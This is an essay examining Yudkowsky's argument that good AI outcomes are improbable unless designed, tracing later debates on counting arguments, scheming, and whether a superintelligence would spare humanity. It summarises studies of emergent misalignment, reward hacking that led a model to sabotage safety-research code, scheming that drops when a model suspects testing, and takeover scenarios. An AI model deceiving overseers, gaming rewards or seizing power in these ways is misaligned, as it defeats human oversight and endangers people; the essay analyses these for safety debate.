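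Real arguments are messier than this. Some true conclusions have no convincing argument yet, and ten attempts by the same person are unlikely to be independent. Changing the 5% would change all four results. But an argument that is 20 times as likely to turn up for a true conclusion provides only 4.3 bits of evidence, which cannot make up for a ten-bit deficit. The starting figure of 1 in 1,024 assumes a process unrelated to human values, and anyone who accepts it has largely decided the question before hearing the argument.

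### Is the process really unrelated?

Readers of the 2008 post questioned this assumption almost at once. One commenter wrote that Yudkowsky needed a way to rank things by their similarity to humans, and then a reason to put AI near the bottom. The commenter thought shared causal parentage (descent from the same causes) was a plausible measure. But an AI might rank fairly high by that measure. A simulation of a human brain would begin as a particular person's brain, and a hand-written AI would begin as the sort of code that humans write.

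Yudkowsky replied by asking which AI the commenter meant. A Friendly AI would have goals like ours because people had succeeded in giving it those goals. He was presumably suggesting that human authorship alone is not enough, which seems correct, since people also make harmful things such as land mines. But he chose a case in which people succeed. An AI whose makers tried to give it good goals and partly failed is harder to classify and probably more common.

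His reply does touch on this, since it allows for partial control. We can think about such cases roughly in bits. If a good outcome takes 10 bits and the designers reliably fix seven of them, the other three leave a 1 in 8 chance. If it takes 100 bits and they fix 90, the chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as if they had fixed none of the 10. Complexity of value therefore matters a great deal, because designers can have enormous influence over a complicated target and still miss it. These figures assume that the remaining bits come out at random, but they may instead follow from the ones the designers fixed.

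Yvain's example is markets, which consumer demand ties to human wants without making them kind. A builder who offers 1,024 house designs and keeps only the best-selling one gets 10 bits of information from buyers, even if the builder cares only about money. That information covers only what buyers pay for, so the winning design may still pollute a river that none of them lives near.

The market therefore fits Yudkowsky's principle, but it makes the principle harder to apply. Besides showing that an AI has no natural affection for people, one has to check whether human preferences enter the process some other way.

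### Minds made from human text

Human preferences enter language models through training. Developers first train a model to predict a huge quantity of human writing, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) argued that this training makes the resulting minds much less alien than Yudkowsky expects. In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky had described the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner.

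Pope considers the sphere extremely misleading because developers could build only a small fraction of the minds in it. Few learning methods produce powerful minds, and nearly all the available data comes from people. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40. This suggests that training explores far fewer possibilities than a network's size implies. But it doesn't show that those possibilities are close to human values, and 40 adjustable numbers can hold a lot more than 40 bits. The human origin of the data is better evidence for his view, although models also learn from human writing what villains are like.

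He also rejects the comparison with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and ended up with people who care about other things. Pope argues that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and sources of reward, and that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. Developers, however, adjust the network's thinking directly, and the network will presumably have a concept of human values as they do.

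Pope thinks progress in teaching a model any tendency roughly follows the number of examples available. If he is right, the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to how hard it is to instill, and ordinary decency might take far more bits to write out than some narrow goal and still be easier to train. Yudkowsky had named copying a strawberry down to its cells, without destroying the world, as the harder goal to instill. Pope agrees that it would be hard and says this is because there are almost no examples of anyone doing it, whereas the training data is full of people acting on human values.

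Pope says that to keep an AI from picking up bad goals, developers should avoid rewarding it for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

Nora Belrose and Pope made a more general case in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is improbable because it is a small share of the possible outcomes. They criticized the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, because many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely. They replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more fail on new cases than succeed. Yet trained networks regularly succeed,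 because training strongly favors some solutions over others.

Yudkowsky's figure of 1 in 1,024 comes from the simplest kind of counting argument. He limited the argument to unrelated processes, so Belrose and Pope don't refute it as he stated it, but they give a good reason not to apply the number to a trained network.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, gave what is probably the best reply. He argued that one should count the programs that could carry out the functions, rather than the functions themselves, and give simpler programs more weight. Under this method, networks should succeed on new cases, because a short rule that fits the data gets more weight than a long memorized list. Schemers might still outnumber sincere models among the simple programs that do well in training. This answers the objection to counting but makes the count much harder to do, because there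 is no accepted way to measure how simple a scheming mind and a sincere one are for a neural network to represent.

The success of neural networks is also a limited reply to Yudkowsky. Researchers usually test a network on cases much like those it learned from. An AI that could seize power without being stopped would be in a situation unlike anything in its training, so good results on ordinary cases are weaker evidence of what it would do then.

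### What training instills in practice

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how values spread from one kind of training to other behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect went away when the researchers changed the requests in the training examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class.

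The result counts against treating the parts of human morality as independent. Training on a single bad habit shifted many traits together, so good traits may also come together and take fewer bits to specify than a list of them would suggest. But the model also acquired hostile opinions that its training data did not contain, so developers who aim at one trait can change many others without meaning to.

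Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar under more realistic conditions, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, though the model still cheated.

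Training aimed directly at the problem has had better results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against deceiving people. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

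Blind selection would almost never produce a model that follows its developers' principles in more than 99% of test cases, so 1 in 1,024 is the wrong starting figure for an AI that people have trained. The 0.4% figure is a risky substitute, because it describes a model that often suspected it was being tested and had no real power to gain. A forecaster has to choose a figure somewhere between the two, and the results in the table vary widely with that choice.

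## How has the argument fared in later debates about AI?

People rarely cite "Contaminated by Optimism". Later writers link much more often to its companion piece, "Anthropomorphic Optimism", which has about 90 points on LessWrong to the post's 22. "Contaminated by Optimism" drew more comments, 78 to 60, but many of them are about how Yudkowsky moderated the blog and whether blogging was a sensible way to save the world. In their 2012 rerun of the post, volunteers reposting the Sequences for discussion summarized it as advice to avoid letting optimistic thinking suggest ideas. They left out its claim that good outcomes are improbable unless someone designs them.

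The argument comes up much more often than "Contaminated by Optimism" is cited. Yudkowsky made it again in 2021 and 2025 without mentioning the post, and optimists and pessimists about AI still accuse each other of believing what suits them.

### Wish lists and mechanisms

In 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of written conversations with other researchers. In one of them he told Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, that any consistent and reasonable story about underlying mechanisms leads to less optimistic forecasts than "freely combining surface desiderata". He considered this a critical insight. Desiderata are the properties someone wants a design to have. A planner can write down that an AI will solve very hard problems and never deceive anyone without any apparent contradiction. But the two goals may conflict once the planner has to explain how the machine works, since whatever makes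 it good at solving problems could also make it good at deceiving people.

Yudkowsky explained optimism about AI in much the same way in another of the conversations. He thought optimists described their hopes so abstractly that the descriptions could change to suit the conclusion. This differs slightly from his 2008 explanation, that the forecaster's idea came from a wish, because a forecaster with no wishes could still be vague.

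Shah did not see why the insight should hold for every consistent story. In a later discussion on LessWrong he accepted the abstract point but thought it had little to do with his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Someone who freely combined the most hopeful properties would put the chance of catastrophe at about zero, and Shah's own estimate was far higher. He said he based his predictions about AI systems on what training selects for. He granted that a looser model is worse, other things being equal, but argued that nobody can say which way its errors will go without first assuming that its user is biased, and he didn't think he was biased towards optimism.

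The LessWrong user Vaniver thought that loose models err towards optimism anyway. Dropping a requirement can't reduce the number of solutions, so people who overlook requirements will think a problem is easier than it is. Vaniver had once refused to believe Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A commenter changed Vaniver's mind by asking for a complete voting rule, which Vaniver could not write.

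The two of them tested the question on whole numbers. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of each feature separately and multiplies. Half of all numbers are even and half are odd, so this method gives a 25% chance that a number is both, but the true chance is zero. Shah replied with numbers that are even and divisible by 4. The method gives half of a quarter, or 12.5%, but every multiple of 4 is even, so the true chance is 25%. Multiplying gives too high an answer when features conflict and too low an answer when they go together, and Shah saw no reason to expect one error more than the other.

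In both examples the multiplied figure is halfway between the lowest and highest values the truth could have, so the arithmetic alone favors neither side. But such estimates can mislead someone who uses them to choose a plan, because errors that balance out over all plans do not balance out among the plans that look best. A planner comparing these two descriptions would pick "even and odd", at 25%, over "even and divisible by 4", at 12.5%, even though the first cannot work.

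Shah accepted that searching can cause a systematic error of this kind. If ten safety plans all depend on the same fact, and that fact has a 10% chance of being true, someone who treats the plans as ten independent 10% chances will think there is a 65% chance that at least one works. The real chance is at most 10%. Shah said he did not reason that way.

Vaniver's practical example was an analysis of cultured meat in which bigger bioreactors do better on some criteria and smaller ones on others. The projections, however, assume progress on all the criteria at once. Shah's was OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. People had expected it to need special methods for long-range planning, teamwork and hidden information, and doubted that one algorithm could manage all of these. By Shah's account, a fairly ordinary training method was enough.

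Vaniver concluded that the available methods of thinking about AI give answers that are too hopeful, and that people should look for better methods. Shah thought the existing methods could be wrong in either direction but were still usable for estimates. Shah seems to be right about forecasts in general, and Vaniver about forecasts that depend on somebody finding a plan that works. But the same problem affects people who search for disaster scenarios, because they will tend to pick ones whose steps each look likely but don't fit together.

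Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what to do. Shah advised forecasters with time to spare to check how the features fit together and to fill in a scenario until the inconsistencies show, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted from the optimists.

### Useful humans and purple whales

Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the supplement, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* responds to people who still expect an AI to value humans for their different point of view. In 2008 he had suggested that the AI might keep 20 people and disturb their brains. He and Soares now suggest that it would design a range of AI minds, which could be more varied than people and cheaper to run. They add that a human and an AI playing chess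 together do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI makes by itself.

Their diagnosis is the same as in 2008. They add that people who reason this way imagine only stories where the AI does what humans would like, not the far larger number where it does something else.

The examples from chess and medicine are good evidence that an AI would not keep people as assistants, but they don't apply to an AI that values people for some other reason. To argue against that possibility, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the 2008 point that an AI would keep humans only if they were the best available means to something it wants.

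Another page of the supplement, *Are you just pessimistic?*, addresses readers who hear both hopeful and frightening stories and decide that the truth must be in between. Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to imagine a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Someone could fill a book with stories of how this came about, but giving it even odds would still be absurd. The outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful is aiming at it, and they think the same is true of a good future with superintelligent AI.

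The whale comparison works well against counting stories, but it is loaded. AI developers are trying to produce AI that treats people well, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. Human survival also covers a much wider range of futures than eight purple whales do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about developers by arguing that current methods give people very little say in what an AI ends up pursuing. That is a claim about training, and the whale comparison does not support it.

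### Why an AI might spare people

Some people argue that a powerful AI would leave humans alive even if it had little or no need of them. One such argument relies on a long-established result in economics, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. So an AI might still find it worthwhile to trade with people.

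Yudkowsky rejected this in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), arguing that the principle does not guarantee the weaker party enough to live on and did not save horses from slaughter once there were cars. An AI able to take what it liked would trade with people only if their work was worth more to it than the land and sunlight that keep them alive. In the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he had similarly written that a paperclip maximizer and a cheesecake maximizer might negotiate, but each would still prefer the other dead. A bargain between them would be safe only while neither could win outright.

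The 2008 commenter steven, who thought a paperclip maximizer might spare people in case someone was simulating it, also explained why people with the same worry need not make paperclips. Minds with human-like goals would probably control far more simulations than paperclip maximizers or any other single kind of mind indifferent to people. Indifferent minds might control more in total, but they want different things, so they share no wish for the AI to satisfy.

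This is a real mechanism, and the reply about paperclips doesn't refute it. But even if someone may be watching, it doesn't follow that the watcher wants people kept alive and comfortable. People run simulations for many reasons, and a forecaster who wants humanity to survive could easily think of a watcher who cares and not consider any others.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, has argued that a superintelligent AI might spare humanity out of slight kindness. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, quotes his reasons. Christiano argues that keeping humans around would take so little of the AI's resources that even a tiny preference would decide whether it did. He thinks an AI could plausibly come to care a little about the civilization that created it in many different ways. He also says that most human societies would spend more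 than a trillionth of their resources, which he puts at $100 a year for all of humanity, on a great many random goals.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay replies to the part of Christiano's argument about how few resources kindness would take. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, but Arnault will not send $77 to anyone who asks. This shows that having the resources for a kindness is no reason to do it. But Christiano also offered a reason, so the reply addresses only half of his argument.

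A more serious difficulty is that Christiano wrote of tiny preferences "one way or the other". If keeping people alive takes almost no resources, a faint dislike of them would also be enough for an AI to decide against it, as would a small worry that they might build a rival AI. A slight interest in people also doesn't mean that an AI would leave them free to live as they like. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the general point that happy and free people are seldom the most efficient solution to a problem.

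It is hard to tell from an argument whether its author started with a hope, but one can check whether the same reasoning could have led to an unpleasant conclusion. Christiano's point about cost passes this check because his wording allows for a bad result. His point about caring is more open to Yudkowsky's objection because it rests partly on how human societies spend their money. That is anthropomorphism unless there is some reason to expect an AI to resemble people in this respect.

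Violet Hour thinks language models take in human value judgements because they learn from human writing, and this greatly affects the forecast. Assuming AI becomes advanced enough to transform the world, Violet Hour gives a 98% chance that people will build goal-directed superhuman AI, a 7% chance that its values would lead to human extinction if it realized them, and an 83% chance that it could realize them. Multiplied together, these give about a 6% chance of extinction. If the 7% were 90%, the result would be 73%, so nearly all of the disagreement with Yudkowsky could be about that one number.

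A reader replied with a thought experiment in which people breed octopuses for generations to predict text from the internet. The reader argued that these octopuses would be more like humans than wild ones are, but that it would still be frightening if they became smarter than people and worked their way into important systems. Violet Hour agreed with both points but disagreed about whether the octopuses would be human-like enough to make extinction unlikely, and thought the chance of it was small.

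### Who is biased?

When Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope began to call their position "AI Optimism", a critic took the name as a warning sign. The critic, a novelist, defined optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve and bad outcomes less. Optimism had been useful in the critic's writing career, where three novels went unpublished before a bestseller and each failure lost only time. The critic thought the same attitude was reckless when a mistake could destroy humanity's future.

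Belrose answered that she and Pope were instead using the word for a factual belief, that alignment is easy, along with some ethical and political values. Someone else pointed out that people in AI safety often call themselves pessimists, and nobody treats that as an admission of bias.

Belrose is right that the label proves nothing, but her answer doesn't rule out bias, since people who believe something out of hope also think their belief is about the facts. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Shah, one participant said an acquaintance kept pointing out a particular bias in him. He would examine his reasoning, find it sound and dismiss the charge. Eventually he decided they were both right, because he had both good reasons and the bias.

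Belrose also argued that AI safety experts are a self-selected group and more pessimistic than they should be. That may be so, but people who expect AI to go well have more reason to take a job building it, so developers are presumably self-selected for optimism. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured wishful thinking among AI developers. The laboratory findings on desirability bias make it plausible, particularly for frightening and ambiguous outcomes, but nobody knows how large the effect is among developers, whose forecasts matter most.

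Pessimists often say that they would be delighted to be wrong. Violet Hour thinks this is only partly true, because pessimists would like to be wrong in a way that leaves their original forecast looking reasonable. They would find it much less pleasant to learn that their reasoning was bad, or that the projects and community built around it were worth less than they had thought. Another commenter added that some people's careers and reputations depend on the pessimistic belief. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists make more mistakes, and accepts that people have plenty of incentives to believe something rosier.

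Violet Hour estimated whether a superhuman AI could kill everyone if it wanted to, but admits being unsure how much of the answer came from not wanting to look foolish by saying no. Yudkowsky's 2008 list of human failings omits this pressure, which could plainly affect a forecast.

If Anyone Builds It responds to the charge of pessimism by listing subjects on which Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful than most people, including nuclear power and genetic engineering. The list is decent evidence that they are not gloomy by temperament, but it doesn't address Violet Hour's point, which is about attachment to one conclusion after years of defending it.

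Matthew Barnett had complained for some time that the institute's researchers rarely make distinctive predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so no evidence seems able to count against their view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint about the book. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human jobs, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They argue that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The bad behavior it cites from current models looks to them like human failings rather than alien drives, and they note that developers have so far made models safer by trial and error.

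One reply to Barnett's older complaint was that if both sides expect the same events until the catastrophe, his theory is as untestable as the institute's. That is fair up to a point, but a theory can also be untestable whatever its rivals predict, like the theory that the sky may or may not be green. A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand for exclusively empirical evidence. Others defended the book's claim that people get only one try with the first AI that could take over if it wanted to.

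Both sides have a problem with evidence. If an AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, its good behavior today is poor evidence against the pessimists, but that also lets them keep their conclusion whatever the models do. The optimists are using today's models to predict a situation that no model has been in. Mechanize has a financial stake in the answer, and Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years on his, but neither fact shows who is right.

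In a comment on the 2008 post, Will Pearson became the first to ask Yudkowsky whether he had wanted a particular answer when he was working out how powerful AI could become, and whether he wanted it to be powerful so that it could stop death. Yudkowsky said yes to both. Another reader asked if he was allowing for the effect of those hopes on the ideas that came to him. Yudkowsky replied that he could not treat his wish for a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as proof that such a rise was impossible.

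That is true, but the reader had only asked him to discount for the wish. The question remains despite Yudkowsky's later pessimism. By 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, he thought humanity would very probably not survive powerful AI, but that forecast still depends on the belief that AI can become enormously powerful, which he had once hoped was true. If he first took up the idea because he wanted it to be true, by his own account he had already made most of the mistake, but not if he reached it by thinking about what computers can do that brains can't. His answer to Pearson leaves both possibilities open.
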